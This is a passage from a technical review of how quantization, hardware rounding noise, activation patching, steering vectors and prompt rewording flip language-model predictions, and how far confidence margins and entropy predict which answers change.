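| Format | Flips, 9B model | Share with top probability below 0.7 | Highest top probability among flips | Flips, 27B model | Share with top probability below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
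| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 183 | 100% | 0.663 | 264 | 99% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 374 | 98% | 0.867 | 520 | 97% |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 1,108 | 90% | 0.941 | 1,000 | 89% |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 1,426 | 86% | 0.969 | 1,502 | 79% |

The original 9B model's top probability was below 0.7 on only 16.3% of the questions, and the original 27B model's was below 0.7 on 17.7%. These counts imply that NVFP4 flipped about 24% of the 9B model's low-confidence decisions. On the 18,125 questions where the 9B model was at least 90% confident, NVFP4 flipped 11 decisions, or about 6 in 10,000. The flip rate was therefore about 400 times as high in the low-confidence group.

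Before they had any results, Blagojevich and Sunderland registered the prediction that flips would concentrate at low confidence. Their criterion was that at least 80% of flips should fall below a confidence of 0.7. They scored the prediction on the 9B model, and the figures for the 27B model are exploratory. NVFP4 on the 27B model would have narrowly missed the criterion.

Confidence gave a clean cut-off only at 8 bits, where neither format flipped any decision that either original model had made with at least 90% confidence. At 4 bits, Q4_K_M flipped 4 of the 27B model's 19,233 such decisions, and NVFP4 flipped 28. The flipped decisions had wide margins. An option with a probability of 0.969 leads every other option by at least 3.4 logits, because no other option can have a probability above 0.031. Rounding must sometimes change a margin by that much.

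Blagojevich and Sunderland also measured a "noise floor", the number of decisions that change without any further quantization. On a subset of 2,400 questions, restarting the NVFP4 server with identical settings changed 20 decisions on the 9B model and up to 22 on the 27B model, while quantizing to NVFP4 had changed 139 and 136 respectively. Restarting llama.cpp, the program that ran Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, changed none.

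Three launches of the 27B model in NVFP4 differed from the original on 137, 139 and 137 decisions, and from one another on between 4 and 22. Chance partly determined which near ties flipped after each restart, so there is a limit to how well anyone can predict individual flips. A confidence score can identify the group of vulnerable decisions better than it can predict which of them will change on a particular server.

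In all four formats, answers flipped more often on the study's private operational data than on the public questions. Low confidence explained this difference better than input length, which the researchers had expected to be the reason. The change in decisions did grow with length in three of the formats.

### Measuring margins in units of noise

A reward model's scores are on an arbitrary scale, so a top probability of 0.7 has no special meaning for it. Shewale and colleagues therefore divided the margin between two answers by σ, the standard deviation of the changes quantization made to all of that model's margins. They tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using up to four 4-bit methods on each, for 30 settings in total.

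Across all settings, 88.9% to 100% of flips came from comparisons with an original margin below 2σ. Much of this follows from the rule itself. If Gaussian noise of constant size acts on margins spread evenly around zero, 97.9% of flips will have margins below 2σ. The finding is still informative, because noise that was much larger on confident comparisons would have produced many more flips beyond 2σ.

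The margin alone ranked flipped comparisons above unflipped ones with an AUROC of 0.927 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Dividing by σ did not improve this ranking, because it rescales all of a model's margins equally, but it did help to compare models. Under NF4, a common 4-bit format, the share of comparisons within 2σ of a tie fell from 24.9% for the smallest model to 7.0% for the largest, and the share of RewardBench decisions that flipped fell from 6.8% to 1.2%. Small reward models are fragile because more of their comparisons are close to a tie relative to their noise.

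The Gaussian rule predicted too many flips in all 30 settings, even when Shewale and colleagues estimated σ on half of the pairs and tested it on the other half. For the smallest model in NF4, it predicted 11.8%, but the observed rate was 7.5%. They do not explain the gap. Coarse rounding may contribute to it by shrinking margins. With simple 4-bit rounding, the smallest model's margins shrank by about 40%. Shrinking a margin of 10 to 6, or a margin of 1 to 0.6, raises the measured σ without flipping the answer. However, adding shrinkage to the Gaussian rule improved predictions in only 17 of the 30 settings, so it explains at most part of the gap.

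The rule instead predicted too few reversals for some generative judges, which are language models that compare two answers by writing "A" or "B". With simple 4-bit rounding, Qwen2.5-3B reversed 37.6% of its judgements, while the rule predicted 23.6%. About 90% of its comparisons were within 2σ of a tie before rounding, so the rounding was large relative to nearly all of its preferences. Judges also flipped comparisons with margins of 3σ to 5σ, where Gaussian noise would reverse almost none.

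### When conversion damages the model

Margins should stop predicting flips once the noise is much larger than most margins. Rane (2026) shows this in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*. Rane used software from four suppliers to convert four image classifiers and DistilBERT, a small text model that labels sentences as positive or negative, to 8 bits. None of these is a large language model, but the decision is again the highest-ranked option.

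For the image classifier ResNet 50, the conversions that preserved accuracy flipped the answers on between 2.4% and 4.1% of 7,854 images. In a typical flip, the original model gave a photograph a probability of 0.14 of being a golden retriever and 0.12 of being a cocker spaniel, and a converted version ranked the cocker spaniel first. The margin between the top two probabilities predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.97 on ResNet 50 and 0.92 to 0.96 on DeiT tiny, a small vision transformer. In one conversion of DeiT tiny that preserved accuracy, 84% of the flips came from the tenth of images with the smallest margins.

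Two networks designed for mobile devices, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, behaved differently. Every 8-bit conversion noticeably lowered their accuracy, and the worst conversion of EfficientNet lowered it by 84 percentage points and changed 98% of decisions. The AUROC of the margin fell as low as 0.68 on MobileNetV3 and 0.63 on EfficientNet, contrary to Rane's registered prediction that it would be at least 0.85 for every conversion. A conversion that changes nearly every answer also changes the confident ones, so the margin can do little to predict which answers change.

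Which images flipped again depended partly on chance, because these converters choose their rounding scales from a small sample of training inputs. Two versions of ResNet 50 from the same converter, built with different samples of 256 images, disagreed on 3.4% of decisions. Each version disagreed with the original model about as often.

*One Model, Two Precisions* finds the same breakdown in a language model, measuring the divergence between probabilities instead of flips. Entropy's rank correlation with how far Qwen3-0.6B's answer probabilities moved was 0.405 at 6 bits but −0.411 at 3 bits. The 3-bit copy answered 24.6% of questions correctly, about the rate of guessing. Its nearly random predictions differed most from the original's where the original was confident, which made the correlation negative.

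The number of bits does not determine when this happens. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) tested Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and chooses among named options. One common 8-bit method changed 30% of its decisions, nearly all because of a single type of layer. Keeping those layers at full precision reduced the figure to 2.9%. A more careful 4-bit method changed 4.3% of decisions on questions like those in the training data, and the model's margin before quantization predicted which decisions changed with an AUROC of 0.91.

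Khan and Tiwari also removed whole layers, a much cruder change than rounding. A simple linear model of how margins changed predicted flip rates on new questions to within 1.1 percentage points for rounding, but was off by as much as 9 points for layer removal and other kinds of pruning. Margins are a good guide to which answers will flip when the disturbance is small relative to typical margins and has no strong pattern of its own. For quantization, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the disturbance is no longer small enough.

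### Different hardware, different rounding

Predictions can also flip without quantization. Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. When a computer adds a long list of numbers, the rounded total depends on the order of the additions, and that order can vary with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests the server processes together. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits.

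Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, traced these errors through five models. GPU programs do most of their arithmetic in 32 bits but lose precision when they store each result in 16. Every layer adds new rounding errors to those it receives from earlier layers and from stored values for earlier tokens. In Qwen3-14B, the mean squared error grew roughly exponentially with depth. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, answers rarely changed while the error in the final vector was small, but changed much more often once it passed a certain size, which Zhu and colleagues call a threshold. The flip rule suggests a more gradual rise, because a large enough set of questions will always include a few that are arbitrarily close to a tie.

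Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect in generated text. They ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests in a group). They used greedy decoding, which should always give the same text. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, produced different texts for more than 90% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH500. With 32-bit arithmetic, this fell to 2.2%.

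The texts diverged where the top two tokens were nearly tied. In one example, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so it wrote "have". The margin in the first run was about 0.125 logits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a change of one rounding step in the logit of "know" would account for the difference.

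*Beyond Reproducibility* measured how this variation depends on a token's probability. It tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of accelerator. Each ran the same prompts 50 times alongside other requests, and the analysis stopped at the first token where any runs differed, so every comparison used the same preceding text. For about 90% of the probabilities, the highest and lowest values across the runs differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1%, the difference reached 5 points. The variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and very small near 0 and 1. Model size made little difference across four versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

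The two studies found opposite effects of batch size. *Beyond Reproducibility* found more variation as batches grew from 2 to 16 requests, while Yuan and colleagues compared batches of 8, 16 and 32 and found more variation in the smaller ones. This may be because the first study used one GPU and the second used two or four.

### Arithmetic and discovery

If the noise has the same spread on every question, the flip rule alone implies that flips concentrate where margins are small. Beyond that, these studies show only that the noise does not grow enough with confidence to offset the wider margins.

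If the standard deviation of the noise were always half the margin, every prediction would flip with the same probability, 2.3%, and confidence would be useless as a guide. The counts for Clef-flash rule out anything close to this. NVFP4 flipped 4.6% of all the model's decisions, but only 11 of the 18,125 made with at least 90% confidence. At the overall rate, about 826 of those would have flipped.

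*Beyond Reproducibility* provides more direct evidence, because it also measured the logits before the softmax. The logits varied by similar amounts at every level of token probability, including near 0 and 1, so the differences in how much the probabilities varied come almost entirely from the softmax. This agrees with the log-odds that Yu and colleagues measured in their mixture-of-experts model.

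Quantization may disturb margins less uniformly. Blagojevich and Sunderland describe work by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), who found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Their model of this shrinkage predicted flip rates for 16 models with a median error of one percentage point. If so, the disturbance grows with confidence. Proportional shrinkage alone cannot reverse a ranking, but it makes predictions easier for the remaining noise to flip. Khan and Tiwari did not find this shrinkage in Laya, where margins moved by a roughly constant amount, so the pattern may depend on the model or the method.

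*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not* (2026) found that positions with high KL divergence between the quantized and original models also have high next-token entropy, according to *One Model, Two Precisions*. This extends the evidence from single decisions to individual tokens in longer reasoning. But equal disturbances to the logits would produce the same association, because a given disturbance changes the softmax output less when the model is confident. The finding therefore does not show that the network computes less reliably when it is unsure. It does suggest that confident positions do not receive enough extra noise to cancel the effect of the softmax.

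### From single choices to generated text

Most of this evidence comes from models that choose once from a short list. Clef chooses an option, a reward model chooses between two answers, and a classifier chooses a label. When a model generates text, it makes hundreds or thousands of choices, and each depends on those before it. If noise flips one token in a thousand, and flips are independent, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one flipped token. The text can therefore change often even when nearly every token is stable.

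Quantization can also change many final answers on longer problems. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that 8-bit and 4-bit versions of large models flipped between right and wrong on 12% to 30% of the multi-step school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 2% to 4% of the short factual questions in TriviaQA. The difference may come from the number of steps, the difficulty of the problems or both, since the models also flipped more often on harder multiple-choice benchmarks. These totals do not show how confident the models were at the tokens where their solutions first went wrong.

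Numerical noise alone can produce large differences between final results. Across the 12 configurations that Yuan and colleagues tested in BF16, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems worth 3.3 percentage points each, had a standard deviation of 9 points. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Small probability gaps explain where two runs can first diverge. After that, later tokens have different contexts, so comparing their probability gaps cannot show whether the first flip caused the wrong answer.

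## Noise, patching and steering inside the network

Rounding disturbs every layer at once, so a flip count cannot show how any one part of the network responded. Researchers can instead disturb a single vector by pausing the model after a chosen layer, changing the residual stream at one position and running the remaining layers. They control the size and direction of the disturbance. They can also test whether the later layers let it change the logits as much at confident positions as at uncertain ones, which the softmax formulas don't determine.

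### How predictions change as noise grows

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) examines whether noise can hide a user's text from someone who obtains a model's stored activations. One experiment added independent Gaussian noise to all 768 numbers of the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. The table shows how much the noise changed the next-token prediction.

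| Noise per number (σ) | Median KL divergence (nats) | KL divided by σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.981 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.781 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 6.049 | 0.06 |

If KL divergence grew exactly as the square of the noise, the last column would be constant. It changes little up to σ = 2 and then falls steeply, because noise cannot do much more to a prediction that it has already ruined. Over the whole range, KL grows roughly as σ to the power 1.64. (Bell's table prints the last noise level as 0.0, but a value of 10 reproduces this exponent.)

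Noise of σ = 1 typically moves the vector a distance of about 28. The nearest vector that a different final token would have produced is about 47 away, so the square law holds for sizeable disturbances. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* also finds that the quadratic formula predicts KL well for moderate disturbances.

At σ = 1, the mean KL was 0.623 nats, higher than the median, so the model's predictions changed more on some texts than on the typical one. According to the formula, these should include texts where the model's predictions were uncertain, but Bell did not sort the results by entropy.

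The formula fails for some larger changes. Bell used gradients to find the 128 directions in which a state at the middle layer most affects the model's loss, then deleted the state's components along them. In Mistral-7B this moved the prediction by 0.065 nats, whereas keeping those components and deleting all the others moved it by 5.29. The quadratic formula would predict a large effect from the first deletion, so Bell infers that the later layers compensated for it. In GPT-2 Small the first deletion had the larger effect, 5.85 nats compared with 2.97. The directions for Mistral were poorly estimated, though. Those found with one sample of 200 texts accounted for only 7% of the squared gradients in another sample.

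### Plateaus and stable regions

Later layers also seem to absorb smaller disturbances. Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the state of the last token near the start of GPT-2 Small. If a is the original vector and d is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, rotating by an angle θ gives

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

The rotation changes the vector's direction but not its length. For random directions d, the KL divergence barely changed until θ reached about 40°, by which point the vector had moved about two-thirds of its length. Heimersheim calls this flat stretch an activation plateau.

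A flat start alone is weak evidence of a plateau, because any quantity that grows quadratically looks flat near zero. Stronger evidence comes from a control in which Heimersheim repeated the rotation from artificial starting vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. For these vectors the KL divergence rose immediately, so the plateaus surround states that the model actually produces.

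In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) measured the distance between final-layer vectors, which should grow in proportion to a small disturbance rather than to its square. They took the last token's state after the first layer, A from one prompt and B from another, and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1.

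One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" instead of "very". The most likely next tokens were "quiet" and "a", respectively. As α increased, the output of Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, stayed nearly constant except for a jump near the middle. Between prompts with similar meanings, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a roughly steady rate.

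Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while the output of untrained models changed almost linearly. They saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma.

Stable regions suggest how uncertainty and sensitivity could be linked inside the network, before the softmax. On the path from "quiet" to "a", the gap between the two tokens' logits changed mostly at the boundary between regions, so near that boundary the tokens are almost tied and a small movement has a large effect. But the states along this path are artificial, and a real state can be both uncertain and stable. For example, many adjectives can follow "was very", yet the output hardly changed as the state began to move away from that prompt. If most uncertain predictions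 lie well inside a region, their high entropy is not a sign that the network is near a boundary.

### Error correction and direction

Error correction may explain plateaus. Many researchers think language models store more features than a vector has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A feature is a property of the text, such as its language or the gender of a person it mentions, and each has its own direction in the residual stream. Because there are more features than dimensions, these directions must overlap, so every active feature adds a little false signal to others. The network would need to suppress these false signals and preserve the real ones.

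Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models treat feature directions specially. They found a direction for gender, for example, by averaging the differences between states for matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated states at layer 2 towards one such direction, towards another and towards mixtures of the two. For each, they recorded the angle at which the response in the second-to-last layer passed half the largest response that both directions could each reach alone.

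Suppose breaking the plateau takes a push of size s₁ along the first direction alone or s₂ along the second. A mixture with parts x₁ and x₂ breaks it when

(x₁/s₁)^p + (x₂/s₂)^p = 1

When p = 2, a push along either direction has the same effect as an equally large mixture of the two. When p is above 2, a mixture must be larger than a push along one direction to have the same effect, as expected under error correction.

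The median p was 2.30 for pairs of directions from matched sentences, 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into features), and 2.16 for directions an algorithm chose because they strongly affect later layers. It was between 1.97 and 2.02 for three kinds of control direction. Pairs from matched sentences also gave values above 2 in five more models. One of the six models was Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had not found the usual stable regions in Gemma. The two studies used different methods and perhaps different versions of Gemma.

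This preference for features is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to be only about 5% larger than either direction alone to break the plateau, compared with 41% if each feature had a fully independent threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect p to be higher for the model's true features, because errors in finding a direction pull the estimate towards 2. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used moderately misaligned directions. They also consider other explanations for plateaus, such as later layers that pull any unusual state back towards the normal range without correcting individual features.

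The differences between single directions matter more than the exponent for the link between uncertainty and fragility. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive directions changed the output up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive, measured by KL divergence. By comparison, the softmax is about 25 times as sensitive to a small change in the logit gap at an even two-way split as at a 0.99/0.01 prediction. A push in a responsive direction at a confident position could therefore move the prediction more than an equal push in an unresponsive direction at an uncertain one.

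### Plateau width and entropy

If the first premise held inside the network as well as at the softmax, confident predictions should have wider plateaus. None of these three studies compares plateau width with the entropy of the prediction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that the overall size of the response varied substantially from text to text, but they took medians over 30 texts, which removes the variation needed for a comparison with entropy.

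Such a comparison would have to separate the network's contribution from that of the softmax. In some experiments, Stefan Heimersheim measured a plateau's width as the distance at which KL divergence reached 0.5 nats. An even two-way split reaches that threshold when its logit gap changes by 2.2, while a 0.99/0.01 prediction reaches it when the gap narrows by 4.3. The confident prediction would therefore seem to have a plateau about twice as wide even if the layers before the softmax responded identically in both cases, and in proportion to the disturbance. Measuring the distance between late-layer vectors, as Janiak and colleagues did, would show whether the layers themselves respond less to a disturbance when the prediction is confident.

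### Patching

Researchers can also patch a state instead of adding noise to it. For example, they can run the model on "She rowed to the bank" and save the residual stream at "bank" after layer 10. They then run the model on "She drove to the bank", replace the state at the same layer and position with the saved one, and let the later layers continue. If the predicted next words shift from banking towards rivers, the saved state carried information about which meaning of "bank" applied. Repeating the swap at every layer shows where that information affects the output.

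Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, did this in both directions with three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The word that settles the meaning has to come before the patched position. Patching at "bank" could not work for one of their examples, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", because these models cannot use later words, so the state at "bank" would be the same in both sentences.

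They found that the two states of an ambiguous word differed most in the middle layers and became more alike in the last layers, where the predictions differed most. Patching the late layers still changed the output. Two similar states can therefore lead to very different predictions, so the size of an internal difference is a poor measure of its effect.

The way researchers score a patch also creates part of the apparent link between uncertainty and sensitivity. The table shows a patch that always lowers the leading token's logit by 2 relative to the only other candidate.

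| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in probability | KL divergence (nats) | Fall in logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 2 |

The patch changes the logit gap equally at all four positions, but measuring its effect by probability or KL divergence makes it seem important at the uncertain position and almost inert at the most confident one. A researcher who patched many positions and ranked them by the fall in probability would rank uncertain positions highest, even if every patch had changed the logit gap by the same amount.

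The same effect distorts comparisons between components at one position. Suppose a corrupted input gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, the clean input gives it 0.99, and four components each restore a quarter of the difference in logits. Restoring them one after another raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.09, 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99. The second and third components each seem to account for 42% of the recovery, and the first and last for only 8% each. Restoring the components in a different order would change which ones seem to contribute most.

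A ratio of KL divergences can also exaggerate differences. Scott and colleagues divide the patched prediction's divergence from the original prediction by its divergence from the prediction of the source run, which supplied the patch. As the patched prediction approaches the source run's, the denominator approaches zero and the score grows without limit. Reducing the denominator from 0.01 to 0.001 nats makes the score roughly ten times as large, even though the patched prediction nearly matches the source run's in both cases.

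The logit gap is better for measuring how strongly a component influences the output, because it does not saturate. However, it covers only the two tokens the researcher named, and a large change in it may have no practical effect. In the last row of the table, the gap falls by 2 and the model still picks the same token more than 99% of the time. To tell whether the text would change, a researcher needs the probabilities or the text itself.

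### Which layer to examine

The entropy of a model's output is a single number for each position, although dozens of layers contribute to the prediction there. A researcher can use it to choose which position to examine, but needs other measurements to find the layer or component responsible, and those can give conflicting results.

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, looked for the layers responsible when typos, scanning errors or words that sound alike make a model fail. They measured the cosine distance that the average state at each layer moved when the text was corrupted, and how many failed answers the model got right after they patched in the clean state at that layer. They treated the patching results as reliable only if replacing the states at all layers restored at least 80% of the failed answers. Two of the five models in their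 main comparison, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, met this threshold.

In both models, restoring states tended to help least in the layers where they had moved most, with rank correlations from −0.72 to −0.88. Patching worked best in the early layers, between layers 1 and 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3. But in Phi-3.5, the size of the movement distinguished failed answers from successful ones only from around layer 20.

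Neighbouring layers behave alike, so each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. In Gemma-2-9B the correlation was positive, at 0.389, but its patching results did not pass the reliability test. Part of the negative relationship may come from the procedure, since an early patch lets all the later layers work from a clean state. That explanation would fit Llama-3, where the differences grew towards the output, but it is harder to reconcile with Phi-3.5, where Labiosa and colleagues report that they were large in the early layers and then shrank.

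Labiosa and colleagues also trained adapters, small additions to a few layers at a time, to compensate for the corrupted text. In Llama-3, an adapter in layers 5 to 9 lowered accuracy on corrupted maths problems by 6.4 percentage points, while one in the last five layers raised it by 1.1. The layers that patching had identified were therefore poor places for a repair. The researchers explain that an adapter affects how the model processes every input, including clean ones, and that an early change affects all later computation.

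Comparing the two models shows why internal movement is not a proxy for a changed answer. With three further kinds of typing error, Llama-3's final-layer states moved about four to five times as far as Phi-3.5's, but 87% to 90% of Llama-3's correct answers stayed correct, compared with 60% to 72% of Phi-3.5's.

### Steering during a solution

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied when a steering vector can still change a model's final answer to a problem. They used Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

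They first measured how uncertain the final answer was at every token. They kept the text up to a given token, tried several alternatives at that position, sampled many continuations of each and recorded the final answers. Weighting these answers by the tokens' probabilities gave an outcome distribution, the chance of each final answer from that point on. Doing this for one solution can require generating millions of tokens.

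To steer the model towards a particular answer, they took the average state in 500 solutions that ended in that answer and subtracted the average in 500 that did not. They added this vector at a chosen token and at every token the model generated after it. They measured steering success as the share of ten steered continuations that reached the target answer, minus the share that would have reached it without steering.

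The main example is a problem about a book that sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit. The task is to find the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly but then wrote that it would "calculate the loss", and chose 3% loss. The word "loss", at token 114, shifted the outcome distribution sharply away from the right answer. Steering towards the right answer worked fairly well before that token but failed almost completely after it.

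Across the positions in this solution, steering success correlated with the probability of reaching the target answer without steering (R = 0.57, both on logarithmic scales). The average correlation over four examples was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best when the model is unsure of its final answer.

The evidence for this is limited. The four problems were chosen because the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten trials, and neighbouring positions in one solution are not independent. The correlation also uses the probability of the target answer rather than a measure of uncertainty. That probability is high both when the model is undecided and when it is already nearly certain of that answer, and in the second case steering can add little.

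Simple arithmetic could also produce much of the correlation. Suppose the vector always raises the log-odds of the target answer by 2. The answer's probability then rises by 0.03 if it starts at 0.005, by 0.43 if it starts at 0.4, and by only 0.04 if it starts at 0.95. When the starting probability is low, the gain is nearly proportional to it, which gives a straight line on logarithmic scales. The sudden loss of control at "loss" could occur because the target answer had become so unlikely, even if the vector still raised its log-odds by the same amount afterwards.

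Uncertainty about an answer also differs from the entropy of the next token. Before "loss", the model wrote out a formula and copied numbers from the question. Many of those tokens were probably easy to predict, even though the final answer was still uncertain. Steering that began at such tokens could succeed because Zur and colleagues kept adding the vector as the model continued, including when it produced "loss". To test whether a single position was sensitive, they would have needed to add the vector only there.

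The model's internal states may provide an estimate of how open the answer is with less computation. Zur and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, to predict the outcome distribution on ten problems. At layer 8, the KL divergence between its predictions and the sampled distribution was 0.11 nats. It was 0.19 nats for a probe that used a different model's states for the same text, and 0.85 for always guessing the most common answer. The model's own states therefore seem to carry some information that the text alone does not. But the test positions came from the same solutions as the training positions, so the probe may do worse on a new problem.

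### When the push does not depend on the question

Steering can shift logits by nearly the same amount on quite different questions. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "origami" to Llama-3.1-8B's states and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher than the logit for "YES". The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 logits on this question and by 3.22 on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999.

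If a push is the same size on every question, the original margin determines which answers flip. Here "NO" still led by 0.77 logits after the injection, though the probability of "YES" relative to "NO" had risen from 2% to 32%. The same push would have reversed any answer with an original margin below 3.19 logits. This supports the first premise for a directed disturbance, at least in one model and for yes-or-no questions. But Hahami and colleagues averaged over their control questions and did not check whether the shift varied with the model's confidence in each answer.

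The effect also depended on the layer. Averaged over strengths, injections at the earliest layer raised "YES" by 1.65 logits, while those from layer 8 onwards lowered it by 0.1 to 0.4. The part of the disturbance along the injected direction shrank as it passed through later layers, which again suggests that the network absorbs some disturbances.

### Steering only at uncertain tokens

A developer might save effort, or disturb the text less, by steering only where entropy is high. To show that entropy helps, an experiment would have to compare this rule with steering at the same number of random positions, using the same vector and strength. Neither Zur and colleagues nor Hahami and colleagues made this comparison.

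Considering the softmax alone, steering by the entropy rule would change more tokens than steering at random positions. Suppose the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at 200 of a text's 1,000 positions, which are close calls, and 0.99 and 0.01 at the other 800. A vector applied at 100 positions raises the second-ranked token by 2 logits relative to the first. Under greedy decoding, the entropy rule changes all 100 tokens because it selects only close calls. Random selection changes about 20, because the push is too weak to flip any of the confident tokens. Under sampling, the push would change about 43 tokens with the entropy rule and 13 with random positions. These estimates assume that every push raises the second-ranked token and affects only the position where it is applied.

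The second assumption is doubtful, because later tokens can draw on the altered state through attention. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. With the best settings, the model was right 88% of the time, so a change within a sentence had reached the prediction at the end of the prompt. In a simpler version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, the final token's attention increased most toward the injected sentence in all 32 attention heads of the next layer.

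Steering at a confident token could therefore leave that token unchanged but change an uncertain one many words later. Steering at random positions would then work better than the estimate above suggests. Counting only the tokens that changed at the steered positions would miss this effect, so the comparison would have to use the final answers and some measure of how much each method damaged the text.

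## Adversarial and other changes to the input

Rounding, noise and steering disturb a model while it processes a fixed input. A change to the input is harder to measure on the same scale, because two prompts that look almost identical to a person can produce quite different internal states. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, bound the effect on the log-probability of the correct answer. If h is the internal state for one prompt and Δh the distance to the state for another, then to first order

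|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ · ‖Δh‖

In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of distance and gradient, which bounds the change, still grew. Some of this growth may only reflect longer vectors in later layers, and the actual change can be small even when the bound is large. But Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question usually affected the logits more than the question itself, so rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can still shift the logits considerably.

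The gradient in this bound is small when the model is nearly certain of the correct answer, because the log-probability then hardly responds to the logits. Confidence should therefore also make a prediction less sensitive to changes in the input, provided those changes don't move the logits much further on questions the model answers confidently than on others. Whether they do depends largely on how the change arises. Natural variation, such as a new hospital's scanner, isn't chosen by anyone, and an experimenter who rewords questions applies the same rules to all of them, whereas an attacker searches for a change that makes this particular model fail.

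### A new hospital and a new wording

In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested natural variation and rewording together. They fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, a Google model that reads medical images, to answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston. They asked it 861 questions about X-rays from a hospital in Spain.

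The model was right 91% of the time on the Spanish images, and its entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.862. It could keep its error rate to 5% by answering only the 88.5% of questions with the lowest entropy. Entropy can therefore still be useful for finding errors after a natural shift. Identifying which answers the shift itself changed would require images of the same patients from both hospitals.

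In the rewording test, each question had about five paraphrases, and an answer counted as flipped if any of them changed it, which happened on 114 questions. Entropy on the original wording predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.823, and 0.821 on a smaller set of Boston questions. With only two possible answers, entropy and margin rank questions identically. Declining to answer the most uncertain fifth of the questions more than halved the flip rate, to 5.7%, and lowered the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%.

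However, a model can have a high AUROC without being useful. Before fine-tuning, a second model, LLaVA-RAD, answered "yes" to 90% of the Spanish questions. Its answers seldom flipped, and the few that did were its least confident, so entropy predicted the flips with an AUROC of 0.95.

The paraphrases came from *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark on which models' flip rates ranged from 3% to 37%. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Reframing the question, for example from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", changed 25% to 35%. A margin wide enough for one kind of rewording may therefore be too narrow for another.

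### When the right answer is missing

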